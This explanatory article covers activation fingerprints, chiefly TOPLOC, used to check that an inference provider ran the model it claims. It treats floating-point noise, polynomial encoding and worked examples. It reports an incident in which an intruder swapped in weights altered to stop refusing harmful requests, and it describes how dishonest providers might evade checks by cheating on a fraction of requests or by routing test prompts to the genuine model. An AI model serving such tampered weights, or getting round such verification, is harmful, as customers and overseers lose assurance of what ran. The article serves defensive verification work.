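# Activation fingerprints for checking which AI model produced an output

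## Checking which model answered by running it again

An activation fingerprint is a short summary of the numbers a language model computes between its input and its output. A company that runs a model for other people can send a fingerprint with each answer. Anyone with a copy of the same model can then run it over the same text, make their own fingerprint and compare the two. How closely they match is evidence of whether the company ran the model it named.

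Suppose a customer pays for Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, the learned numbers that define it. At the usual two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 140 GB of GPU memory. The company serving it could save money by answering with the 8-billion-weight model from the same family, which needs about 16 GB. It could also quantize the 70B model, which means storing the weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the model needs about 35 GB. In both cases the customer gets fluent text under the name they asked for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this model substitution. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds other ways to save: skipping layers, cutting the context short, using a cheaper hidden prompt, or returning a stored answer to a similar earlier request. Here, substitution means any undeclared change to the weights, prompt,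 numerical precision or cache.

There is some evidence that providers serve models other than the ones they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit by Irena Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with Meta's own weights. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 11 failed an identity test. Neither result proves fraud, because updated weights or a quantization approved by the developer can also shift a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues' test also wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases on endpoints they had built themselves.

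### Who holds what

The provider runs the model and sends back the output and the fingerprint. It controls the hardware and software, and nobody outside can see what it has loaded. The customer has only the prompt and the returned text. To check which model produced the output, the verifier needs the prompt, the output, the fingerprint and its own trusted copy of the claimed weights. The verifier can be a customer with enough hardware or an auditor working for many customers.

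A provider that wants to save money without getting caught may cheat on only a fraction of requests. It may also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. Cai et al. and Bruckner both treat these as the obvious strategies. Fingerprints make them somewhat less effective, because the provider has to attach one to every answer before it knows which answers the verifier will check.

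The method requires the model's weights, so it suits open models, whose weights anyone can download. A customer of a closed model cannot use it because, as Song points out, that customer has neither the weights nor the full context, which may include a hidden system prompt and hidden reasoning. Song notes that the customer also lacks the random seed used to choose words, which matters for checking the choice of words but is not needed to compare activations. For closed models, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which a customer can check without seeing the weights.

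The developer of a closed model, though, has everything needed to verify its own servers, and may have reason to do so. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced the model behind one of the company's endpoints with a copy altered to stop refusing requests, and the copy answered customers for about 53 hours. When Prime Intellect later tested the altered weights, scores on two capability benchmarks had not changed, but refusals on a set of 100 harmful prompts had fallen from 98 to 1. An operator watching only for a drop in quality would have missed the swap. Replay against the genuine weights checks the computation itself, which any change to the weights alters by some amount, though not necessarily enough to stand out from noise.

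### Tokens, activations and replay

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the values they produce are called activations. The model uses the last hidden layer's vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule then uses those scores to pick the next token, usually with some randomness. Fingerprints mostly summarise that last hidden vector, because a change in any layer may show up in it.

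Suppose the customer sends a prompt of 500 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000. The model processes the prompt in a single parallel pass, called prefill, because all 500 tokens are known from the start. It then generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. This stage, called decode, reuses stored values from earlier tokens (the KV cache) to avoid repeating work. Decode uses a GPU inefficiently because the chip has to fetch the weights from its main memory for every new token and does little arithmetic with them each time.

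Once the answer exists, the verifier can process its tokens in parallel, because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, and the verifier already has all 1,500. In this method, called replay, the verifier feeds in the whole text as one long prompt and gets the activations at every position from a single prefill pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefill throughput is three to five times that of decode in practice, so checking an answer takes much less computing time than writing it. The verifier also doesn't need to check every answer, since a provider that cheats routinely will show up in a random sample.

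Replay is also more reliable than giving the same prompt to a trusted copy of the model and comparing the answers. Two honest runs can choose different tokens where two candidates score almost equally, and the texts then diverge. In replay, the verifier runs its copy on the provider's text, including any word the copy would not have picked, and computes the activations. The verifier's activations therefore stay comparable with the provider's to the end of the text, though they are not identical because hardware and software round the same sums differently.

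### Why the text alone is weak evidence

Judging the provider by its answers alone would be simpler, since it requires no fingerprint and no cooperation, and it works fairly well for crude substitutions. Cai and colleagues report that text classifiers are about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and around 80% accurate at telling larger from smaller models in the same series. A provider that substitutes an 8B model for a 70B one therefore runs some risk of being caught. But when Cai and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit quantized versions, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about what guessing would achieve.

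Benchmarks do little better here. In the same study, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. Even quite different models can score about the same on some tests. Zhang and colleagues found that one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" answered much like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.93%. Only competition mathematics showed a clear difference, with GPT-4o-mini at 14.44% and Qwen2.5-7B at 3.33%.

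A more careful approach is to ask many questions and compare the distribution of answers with that of a trusted copy. Bruckner does this with prompts that need only a one-word answer, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. Each model's pattern of answers is stable and distinctive. Across 165 models, the test reached an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at that setting it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. That is impressive for one-word answers, but the impostors were other models in the survey, not quantized copies made for the test, and accuracy fell when the trusted reference ran at a different provider. Tests of this kind can also fail when an endpoint mixes answers from different versions of a model. Cai and colleagues found that when only 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, a standard statistical test on the text detected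 a difference about as often as it would have by chance. These tests also assess an endpoint's overall behavior, so they can't show whether the right model wrote a particular answer.

Turning off the randomness does not fix the comparison either. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own local copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 100 prompts, choosing the top-scoring token every time, and never got an exact match.

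The underlying difficulty is that a token contains little information about what the model computed. Thousands of numbers go into choosing each token, and most small changes to them leave the token unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues often found that more than 95% of tokens were identical under minor misconfigurations when both sides used the same random seed. Those matching tokens are no direct sign of a problem. Some services also return log probabilities, the model's own scores for the tokens it chose, which are more informative. But a provider can decline to offer them, and 4 of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not offer them.

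### Why not send all the activations

Activations have the resolution that text lacks, but they are far too bulky to send whole. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 values in its last hidden vector, and each takes 2 bytes in bf16, the 16-bit number format common in inference. That makes 8,192 bytes for a token whose text is typically a few bytes long. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Prime Intellect's fingerprinting scheme, puts the total for this one layer at 262 KB for every 32 tokens, and at 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each with the 70B model, whose vectors are twice as long.

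The standard way to compare large files without sending them is a cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any size into 32 bytes. Finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible in practice, so equal hashes mean equal files. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the hash, so comparing hashes doesn't reveal how small the difference was. This works well for checking downloads but not activations, because activations from honest runs differ in their last digits. The verifier would get a mismatch both from an honest provider on another type of GPU and from a provider running the 8B model, and couldn't tell the two apart. Ong and colleagues reject an earlier scheme, VeriSplit, because it compresses activations with a cryptographic hash and so cannot tolerate ordinary GPU noise.

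The fingerprint needs the opposite property, that similar inputs give matching summaries and dissimilar ones do not. A function of this type is a locality-sensitive hash. Indyk and Motwani introduced the idea in 1998 to speed up the search for similar items in large collections. The definition, as given by Motwani, Naor and Panigrahy, in *Lower bounds on Locality Sensitive Hashing*, concerns a family of hash functions from which one draws a function h at random. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two inputs, r a distance that counts as near, and c a factor greater than 1. The family is (r, cr, p₁, p₂)-sensitive if, for every pair x and y:

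- when d(x, y) ≤ r, the probability that h(x) = h(y) is at least p₁;
- when d(x, y) > cr, the probability that h(x) = h(y) is at most p₂.

The family is useful only if p₁ is greater than p₂. There is always a range, between r and cr, where the definition gives no guarantee.

For example, take strings of 100 bits, let the distance between two strings be the number of positions where they differ, and let h read one position chosen at random. Strings that differ in 5 positions or fewer then match with probability at least 0.95, and strings that differ in more than 20 match with probability below 0.80. To separate them better, h can read 20 positions, each chosen independently, and count a match only if all of them agree. The probabilities multiply, so the two bounds fall to about 0.36 and 0.01. Near pairs now match at least 30 times as often as far ones, but a single try can miss most near pairs.

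Activation fingerprints borrow the idea of locality-sensitive hashing but do not strictly meet its definition. TOPLOC has "locality sensitive hashing" in its title, but it computes its summary without a random draw. Its verifier measures how far apart two hashes are, rather than whether they are equal, and compares the result with limits that Ong and colleagues set from observed errors. Its verdicts therefore do not rest on the definition's collision probabilities, p₁ and p₂. Even meeting the definition would not rule out cheating, because those probabilities apply to inputs fixed before the function is drawn, whereas a dishonest provider may know the function and look for inputs that suit it.

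Schemes differ in how they compress the vector and how they measure the gap, but they share four steps:

1. While it generates the answer, the provider summarises the activations at some or all token positions.
2. It sends the summary with the text, typically 5 to 20 bytes per token by the estimate of Karvonen and colleagues. The summary then acts as a commitment, since the provider can no longer change its account of the run unnoticed.
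3. The verifier replays the prompt and answer through its own copy of the claimed model in one prefill pass, and summarises the activations at the same positions.
4. It compares the two summaries and accepts the run if the difference stays below a threshold, the largest gap it is willing to put down to honest noise.

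## Why honest runs produce different numbers

Two honest runs of the same model differ because a computer rounds after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. Different GPUs and software add the same numbers in different orders.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Rounding can therefore make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c), which is why programmers call floating-point addition non-associative. Both answers are slightly different from the exact total of 1,008, even though the computer worked correctly each time.

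### Exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. In bf16 the sign takes 1 bit, the exponent 8 and the mantissa 7. With sign bit s, exponent e and mantissa m (a whole number from 0 to 127), an ordinary number has the value

(−1)ˢ × (1 + m/128) × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷

Zero has an exponent of 0. Fp32 has the same sign and exponent fields but 23 mantissa bits, so the formula uses 8,388,608 instead of 128.

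The bf16 format has 128 values between 1 and 2, spaced about 0.0078 apart. The spacing doubles at every power of two, so between 32 and 64 it is 0.25. Rounding to bf16 can change a number by up to 0.4% of its value, compared with at most 0.000006% for fp32.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a bf16 sum, using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. This is just past the midpoint between 1 and the next bf16 value, so it rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. In fp32, both orders give the same bits for these three numbers, but the order of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 can change the last bit of the total in both bf16 and fp32.

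A GPU usually keeps the running total of a matrix multiplication in fp32 and rounds to bf16 when it stores the result. Adding the terms in a different order therefore starts as a tiny difference in the fp32 total. Rounding usually removes this difference, but if the two runs' totals fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between neighbouring bf16 values, the runs store different values and the next layer starts from different inputs.

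### What changes the order

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of long sums. In Llama 3.1 8B, a typical number inside a layer is the sum of 4,096 products. A GPU splits such a sum into parts, computes them in parallel and then adds the partial totals. How the GPU splits the sum depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order to thread scheduling, that is, to which parallel worker finishes first. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, disputes this. Running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gave the same bits every time, and a language model's forward pass normally contains no step in which workers race to add to the same total. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also got identical bits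 whenever hardware, software and batch size were fixed, even on separate GPUs of the same model. The exceptions were certain kernels for integer-quantized weights, which do contain such a race. So most honest noise comes from conditions on the provider's side that the verifier does not know or does not match, rather than from randomness.

The GPU model is one such condition. Nvidia's libraries select different kernels for different chips, and the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, group the products they add differently from one generation to another. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications in fp32 on an A100, an L40S and an H100. With Nvidia's standard library, none of the seven gave bit-identical results on all three GPUs. When the results from two GPUs didn't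 match, 88% to 99% of the output values differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

Attention, the step in which each token's vector draws on those of earlier tokens, can be run with several different kernels. They compute the same formula but can split the sum over earlier tokens into different blocks, so their results can differ. Library updates can change the results for a similar reason. Cankaya found that major updates to the kernel libraries shifted hidden-layer vectors by 1% to 5% of their length, while one minor update changed nothing.

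Providers often spread a large model over several GPUs. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes part of each sum, and the system then adds the parts. Going from two GPUs to four changes how the additions are grouped. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can change the output even when the model always picks the top-scoring token. Placing whole layers on different GPUs avoids this problem because each GPU computes its own sums in full. Cankaya ran one model this way on one, two and four A100s and got identical results.

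Batch size, the number of requests a GPU processes together, is harder to determine because it changes with the load on the server. Each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several of them. A customer's numbers can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The content of the other requests made no difference in any of Cankaya's experiments.

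Replay also causes a mismatch, because the kernels process matrices of very different shapes in prefill and decode. Even a verifier with the same GPU and software will usually add numbers in a different order. Cankaya ranks this mismatch among the smaller effects, together with batch size and tensor parallelism. Number format and quantization matter most, followed by the attention kernel and then the GPU model.

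### From rounding to different text

These differences can change the text a model produces. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, and took the top-scoring token at every step. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Karvonen and colleagues cite this result as evidence that exact reproduction rarely works in practice. Kernels that add in the same order at every batch size made all 1,000 answers identical, but *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that such kernels slow inference.

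Yuan and colleagues recorded the word probabilities at a point where two bf16 runs diverged. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model picked "have" instead. They ran a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The answers to more than 90% of the problems diverged at some point in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32. However, fp32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so few providers would choose it.

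### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3-235B, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. Rounding usually changes a number only slightly. But if two experts nearly tie for the last spot among those few, a small change can switch which one processes the token, and the layer's output may then change a lot.

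In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, in one software engine, then fed the same text through another. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two engines' token probabilities, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, was 0.0015 for this model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model, which sends every token through all its weights. When Ma and colleagues forced the second engine to use the experts recorded in the first, the mixture-of-experts model's divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing explains most of its extra divergence, at least between these two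 engines.

Karvonen and colleagues saw a similar pattern but were less sure of the cause. With the same random seed and set-up, the provider and verifier chose the same token about 99.9% of the time for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only about 95% of the time when the provider used a different inference library. For two dense 8B models, agreement stayed near 99% in every honest set-up. They could not say whether the architecture or the way the libraries implement it was responsible. They also point out that some systems limit how many tokens each expert can take, in which case the content of other customers' requests can affect the result.

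### Why small values suffer most

The rounding error in a sum depends on the size of the numbers being added, which can be much larger than the result. If large positive and negative terms almost cancel, the small remainder still contains the rounding errors from adding the large terms.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Suppose one element of that vector is 1 in both runs, and the next layer adds −1 in the first run and −0.99609375, the neighbouring bf16 value, in the second. The element is now exactly 0 in the first run and about 0.0039 in the second, so the difference is as large as the second result itself. If the element had been 50, the sums would be 49 and about 49.0039. Since bf16 values in that range are 0.25 apart, both runs would store 49 and the difference would disappear.

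Numerical analysts call the first case catastrophic cancellation. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers removes the digits they share and leaves mostly rounding error. Ong and colleagues trace most errors in bf16 transformers to exact zeros that arise this way in one run and not in another. The exponent bits make such a zero easy to spot. In the example above, the exponent is 0 for 0 and 119 for 0.0039.

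### How large the errors are

Ong and colleagues tested this on 2,000 queries to Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the exponents in the last hidden vector from generation with those from replay, at the 2,048th generated token of each answer. They did this for the 64 largest values by magnitude, then the 128 largest, and so on up to all 4,096. The error rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Largest values per vector | Values compared | Wrong exponents | Error rate | Off by 100 or more |
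|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128,000 | 1,027 | 0.80% | 0 |
| 128 | 256,000 | 1,307 | 0.51% | 1 |
| 256 | 512,000 | 9,870 | 1.93% | 1 |
| 512 | 1,024,000 | 21,276 | 2.08% | 1 |
| 1,024 | 2,048,000 | 24,877 | 1.21% | 2 |
| 2,048 | 4,096,000 | 98,917 | 2.41% | 6 |
| 4,096 (all) | 8,192,000 | 696,845 | 8.51% | 16,071 |

Subtracting the 2,048 row from the last row isolates the smaller half of each vector, where 14.6% of values (597,928 of 4,096,000) have the wrong exponent. That is about six times the rate in the larger half and nearly 29 times the rate in the top 128.

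The two halves also differ in the size of their errors. In the larger half, 98% of the wrong exponents are off by exactly one. Such an error can be harmless, because adjacent bf16 values such as 1.992 and 2 can have different exponents. Errors of 100 or more, which indicate that a value was zero in only one run, fall almost entirely in the smaller half. They make up only about 2% of all wrong exponents, so cancellation to exact zero explains the largest errors in this vector but not most of the errors.

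Mantissas are comparable only where the exponents match. For example, 1.992 and 2 are almost equal, but their mantissas are 127 and 0. Among the top 128 values with matching exponents, Ong and colleagues found that mantissa errors grow with the token's position in the answer. Later tokens reuse more values from the KV cache, and each cached value has a small error. The growth was moderate, so long answers are only somewhat noisier than short ones.

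To avoid false alarms, a verifier has to allow for the worst honest run as well as the average one. To find the worst case, Ong and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts on three models, using different combinations of A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs, and compared the top 128 values at intervals. In the worst comparison, 20 of 128 exponents didn't match. One comparison had 16 mismatches with one A100 on both sides, so mismatched hardware added little to the extremes, perhaps because decode and prefill differ even on the same hardware. In a separate test of attention kernels, the worst case was 28 of 128, or 22%, and it occurred with the same kernel on both sides. Where exponents matched, the average mantissa difference in a comparison never exceeded 6.3 steps out of 128, which is at most 5% of a value.

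Ong and colleagues conclude that fingerprints should be compared only on their largest values. The cut-off adds some noise of its own, because the 128th and 129th largest values can be almost equal, and rounding can swap them. In the 2,000-query data, about 2.3% of the top 128 values in one run were not in the top 128 of the other. Shorter lists are not always cleaner in the table, where the error rate is higher for the top 64 than for the top 128, and higher for 512 than for 1,024. The rate stays below 2.5% up to 2,048 values, so noise alone would allow a list much longer than 128. The stronger reason to keep the list short is the size of the fingerprint.

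## How TOPLOC builds and checks a fingerprint

TOPLOC keeps the 128 largest values from each block of 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. For Llama 3.1 8B, a block contains 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 values, so the provider sends about one value in a thousand. The verifier also needs each value's index (its place in the block, counting from 0), which is harder to pack because it takes more than the 2 bytes used for the value.

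Ong and colleagues leave the indices out. The verifier replays the text and finds the largest values itself, and if the provider was honest, nearly all of them have the same indices as the provider's. So the provider only has to send a formula that gives the right value when the verifier puts in an index, and TOPLOC uses a polynomial for this.

### Building the fingerprint

The provider builds the fingerprint from the last hidden vectors, which the model uses to compute its token scores. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a live system of this kind, a training run in which volunteers' GPUs generated answers with a 32-billion-weight model. The software copied the vectors at the scoring step and built a fingerprint every 32 tokens. This work ran on the CPU while the GPU kept generating, and it slowed generation by about 1%.

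Building one fingerprint takes six steps:

1. The provider joins the 32 vectors end to end and numbers the elements from 0 to 131,071.
2. It picks the 128 elements with the largest magnitude, because rounding affects these least.
3. It reads the 16 bits of each value as a whole number from 0 to 65,535. For example, the bits of −2.375 in bf16 give 49,176.
4. It looks for a modulus, here a number m that leaves a different remainder for each of the 128 indices. The remainders replace the indices.
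5. It finds the polynomial that passes through the 128 points (remainder, value), using modular arithmetic.
6. It stores m and the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at 2 bytes each.

The prompt gets one fingerprint of its own, whatever its length. A 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer therefore need 33 fingerprints, which take up about 8.5 KB.

Exactly one polynomial of degree at most k − 1 passes through k points with different indices, just as exactly one line passes through two points. This polynomial has k coefficients, so storing 128 coefficients takes up as much space as storing the 128 values alone, with no extra space needed for the indices.

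This would fail with ordinary decimal numbers because an index of 131,071 raised to the 127th power is about 10⁶⁵⁰, and the largest number the common 64-bit format can hold is about 10³⁰⁸. Modular arithmetic avoids the problem by keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Every result is a whole number smaller than the divisor, so nothing overflows or gets rounded, and each coefficient fits in 2 bytes.

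Fitting the polynomial also requires division. In modular arithmetic, dividing by a means multiplying by its inverse, the number whose product with a leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the modulus. Every number except 0 has an inverse when the modulus is prime, but even numbers have none when it is 65,536. The fitting method divides by the differences between indices, and among any three indices at least two differ by an even number, so the method needs a prime modulus.

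### Checking it

The verifier replays the text through its own copy of the model, joins the vectors into the same blocks and picks its own 128 largest values. For each one, it divides the index by m, puts the remainder into the provider's polynomial and reads the result as a bf16 number. This gives 128 pairs, each with one value from the verifier and one from the provider's fingerprint. The verifier then computes three figures:

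- the number of pairs whose exponents differ;
- the mean difference between the mantissas, over the pairs whose exponents agree;
- the median of those same differences.

The run fails if any of the three exceeds its limit. Karvonen and colleagues point out that TOPLOC uses the same setting for all models.

The exponent count goes up by one for each mismatch, whether the two values are close, like 1.992 and 2, or far apart, like 0 and 50. A few large mantissa differences raise the mean but barely change the median, while a small shift in most of the values changes both. The procedure does not compare signs.

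### A toy example

Suppose each activation is an unsigned two-digit number whose tens digit is the exponent and whose ones digit is the mantissa, so 63 has exponent 6 and mantissa 3. The block has 12 elements, numbered 0 to 11, and the provider keeps the three largest, which are 71 at index 7, 63 at index 2 and 58 at index 5. The fourth largest, 57 at index 4, is left out. The modulus is 101, a prime slightly above the largest possible value. All the indices are below 101, so they already have different remainders when divided by it.

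Newton's method builds the polynomial one point at a time. It starts from

P(x) = 63 + a(x − 2) + b(x − 2)(x − 5)

which equals 63 at x = 2 whatever a and b are. The other two points fix a and b:

- At x = 5 the last term vanishes, so 63 + 3a must equal 58, and 3a = −5. The inverse of 3 is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. So a = −5 × 34 = −170, which is 32 modulo 101.
- At x = 7, 63 + 32 × 5 + 10b must equal 71, so 10b = −152, which is 50 modulo 101. So b = 5.

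Multiplying out gives P(x) = 5x² + 98x + 49. The provider sends the modulus and the coefficients: 101, 49, 98, 5.

The verifier replays the text on a different GPU. The three largest values it gets have the same indices as the provider's, but two of the values differ slightly.

| Index | Verifier's value | P(index) | Exponents | Mantissa difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72 | 71 | agree | 1 |
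| 2 | 63 | 63 | agree | 0 |
| 5 | 59 | 58 | agree | 1 |

There are no exponent mismatches, the mean mantissa difference is 0.67 and the median is 1. With any sensible limits, the run passes.

If rounding instead gives the verifier 57 at index 5 and 58 at index 4, index 4 takes the last place in its top three. The polynomial gives P(4) = 80 + 392 + 49 = 521, which is 16 modulo 101. The verifier compares 16 with its own 58, finds exponents of 1 and 5, and counts a mismatch. This happens even though the provider's value at index 4 was 57, close to the verifier's 58, because the provider didn't include that value when it built the polynomial.

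### Why a missing index gives an arbitrary value

The polynomial's value at index 4 depends only on the three values the provider did include:

P(4) = 81 × 63 + 1 × 58 + 20 × 71 (modulo 101)

The weights 81, 1 and 20 depend only on the indices. If the value at index 2 had been 64 instead of 63, P(4) would have risen by 81, from 16 to 97. Ordinary noise in a value the provider kept can therefore change the result at a missing index to almost any value.

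The same happens with 128 points. The weight on each included value can be any non-zero number below the modulus. If one included value went through all its possible values while the others stayed fixed, the result at a missing index would take every possible value exactly once. The same fingerprint always gives the same result, but for the comparison that result is about as informative as a random 16-bit number.

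A fingerprint from an unrelated model fails by a wide margin because few of its exponents match by chance. A random bf16 number has about a 1 in 256 chance of having a given exponent, so if the verifier's top 128 had no indices in common with the provider's, the expected number of matching exponents would be 0.5. A chance match would also tend to have a large mantissa difference, about 43 steps on average if both mantissas were random. The highest mean difference in Ong and colleagues' honest comparisons was 6.3.

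It also means the exponent count mixes two kinds of error. A mismatch can come from a value that really changed, or from an index that was in only one of the two top-128 lists. Both occur in Ong and colleagues' honest runs, so limits on the count have to allow for both. In their test of attention kernels, one comparison had at most 28 mismatches and shared only 103 of the 128 indices, so most of its mismatches must have come from the 25 missing indices. With one RTX 4090 on each side, no comparison lost more than 9 indices, so at least 11 of the 20 mismatches in the worst case came from exponents that really differed.

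### Decoding a published fingerprint

The documentation for the software package that Ong and colleagues released contains fingerprints small enough to decode by hand. They come from random vectors of 16 elements. The package joins three generated tokens at a time into a block and keeps the four largest values. One of the fingerprints consists of these ten bytes, in hexadecimal:

ff d9 cb b8 9a f1 86 25 54 a0

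Read in pairs, they are the numbers 65,497, 52,152, 39,665, 34,341 and 21,664. The first is the modulus, and the rest are the coefficients, starting with the constant term:

P(x) = 52,152 + 39,665x + 34,341x² + 21,664x³ (modulo 65,497)

The polynomial returns the four original values at these indices:

| Index | Token in block | P(index) | As bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | first | 49,176 | −2.375 |
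| 6 | first | 49,124 | −1.78125 |
| 35 | third | 49,187 | −2.546875 |
| 44 | third | 16,418 | 2.53125 |

The result at index 3, which is not in the set, is 17,192. Read as a bf16 number, it is 168, about 66 times the largest value in the block.

The documentation also shows a check in which every activation is 1% too large. Each of the four mantissas moves by 2 steps, and the package reports four matching exponents and a mean and median mantissa difference of 2.

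The second token in this block contributes no values to the fingerprint, because the package picks the largest values in the whole block rather than a fixed number per token. A full-size block keeps an average of four values per token, but some tokens may have more and others none. A token with no values in the fingerprint can still affect it, because later tokens draw on that token's stored attention values.

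This example also shows that the coefficients use 65,497 as their modulus. All five sample fingerprints in the documentation start with that number, and the coefficients in the example decode correctly modulo it. The algorithm as Ong and colleagues state it requires only that the modulus m give each index a different remainder. The sample indices are all below 80, so a much smaller m would have met that requirement. But the modulus also has to be large enough for the 16-bit values, and 65,497 is prime and still fits in 2 bytes.

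Arithmetic modulo 65,497 cannot represent the 39 whole numbers from 65,497 to 65,535. In bf16, all 39 are codes for "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation, so ordinary activations are unaffected.

The search for m matters because a full-size block has about twice as many indices as there are possible remainders. For example, indices 10 and 65,507 both leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 65,497. If both were in the top 128 with different values, no polynomial could pass through both points, and the provider would have to try another m. If the top values were placed at random, about 6% of blocks would have such a clash.

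With a modulus of 65,536, Llama 3.1 8B could produce such clashes far more often. Each of its vectors has 4,096 elements, so the indices of the same element at two tokens 16 places apart differ by 16 × 4,096 = 65,536. If that element were large at both tokens, the two indices would always clash.

The first choice of m works for every sample. If the package had to move to a lower number that was not prime, it would need a separate prime for the coefficients.

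### Size and computing cost

Most of the saving comes from leaving values out. The table gives the sizes for a 32-token block of Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the provider sends | Bytes per block | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| All 131,072 values | 262,144 | 8,192 |
| 128 values with 4-byte indices | 768 | 24 |
| 128 coefficients | 256 | 8 |
| 128 coefficients and the modulus | 258 | about 8.06 |

The 1,024-fold saving is the ratio of 8,192 to 8, and it falls to 1,016-fold if the modulus is counted. Keeping only the top 128 values with their indices saves a factor of 341, and the polynomial encoding contributes the remaining factor of three. In their abstract, however, Ong and colleagues credit the polynomial encoding for a saving of about 1,000-fold.

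Even that factor depends on using 4-byte indices, which allow for blocks of up to 4 billion values. An index below 131,072 needs only 17 bits. With 17-bit indices, the values and indices together would take 528 bytes, and the polynomial would only halve that.

If a vector has d elements, a block has n tokens and the provider keeps k values, the fingerprint is smaller than the activations by a factor of d × n / k. Llama 3.1 70B has vectors twice as long, so the factor is 2,048. This reduces the 6.7 terabytes of activations from 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens to about 3.3 gigabytes. Longer blocks would reduce storage further, but the same 128 values would then have to represent more tokens.

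Building and evaluating the polynomial takes little computation. Newton's method takes a number of steps proportional to k². For k = 128, that means about 8,000 modular divisions, plus the work of multiplying out the result. To evaluate the polynomial, the verifier can use Horner's method, which avoids computing powers by rewriting, for example, 5x² + 98x + 49 as (5x + 98)x + 49. Each evaluation then takes 127 multiplications and 127 additions, and the verifier needs 128 evaluations per block. The total is about 16,000 multiplications and is also proportional to k². Running an 8-billion-weight model over the same 32 tokens takes roughly 500 billion operations, so almost all of the verifier's work is the replay.

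### In what sense it is a hash

TOPLOC's bytes can look unrelated even when the activations are almost identical, whereas a locality-sensitive hash tends to give matching outputs for similar inputs. In the toy example, changing the value at index 2 from 63 to 64 changes the coefficients from 49, 98, 5 to 85, 77, 32. If the verifier built its own fingerprint and compared the bytes, small numerical differences between honest runs would cause a mismatch, just as they would with SHA-256.

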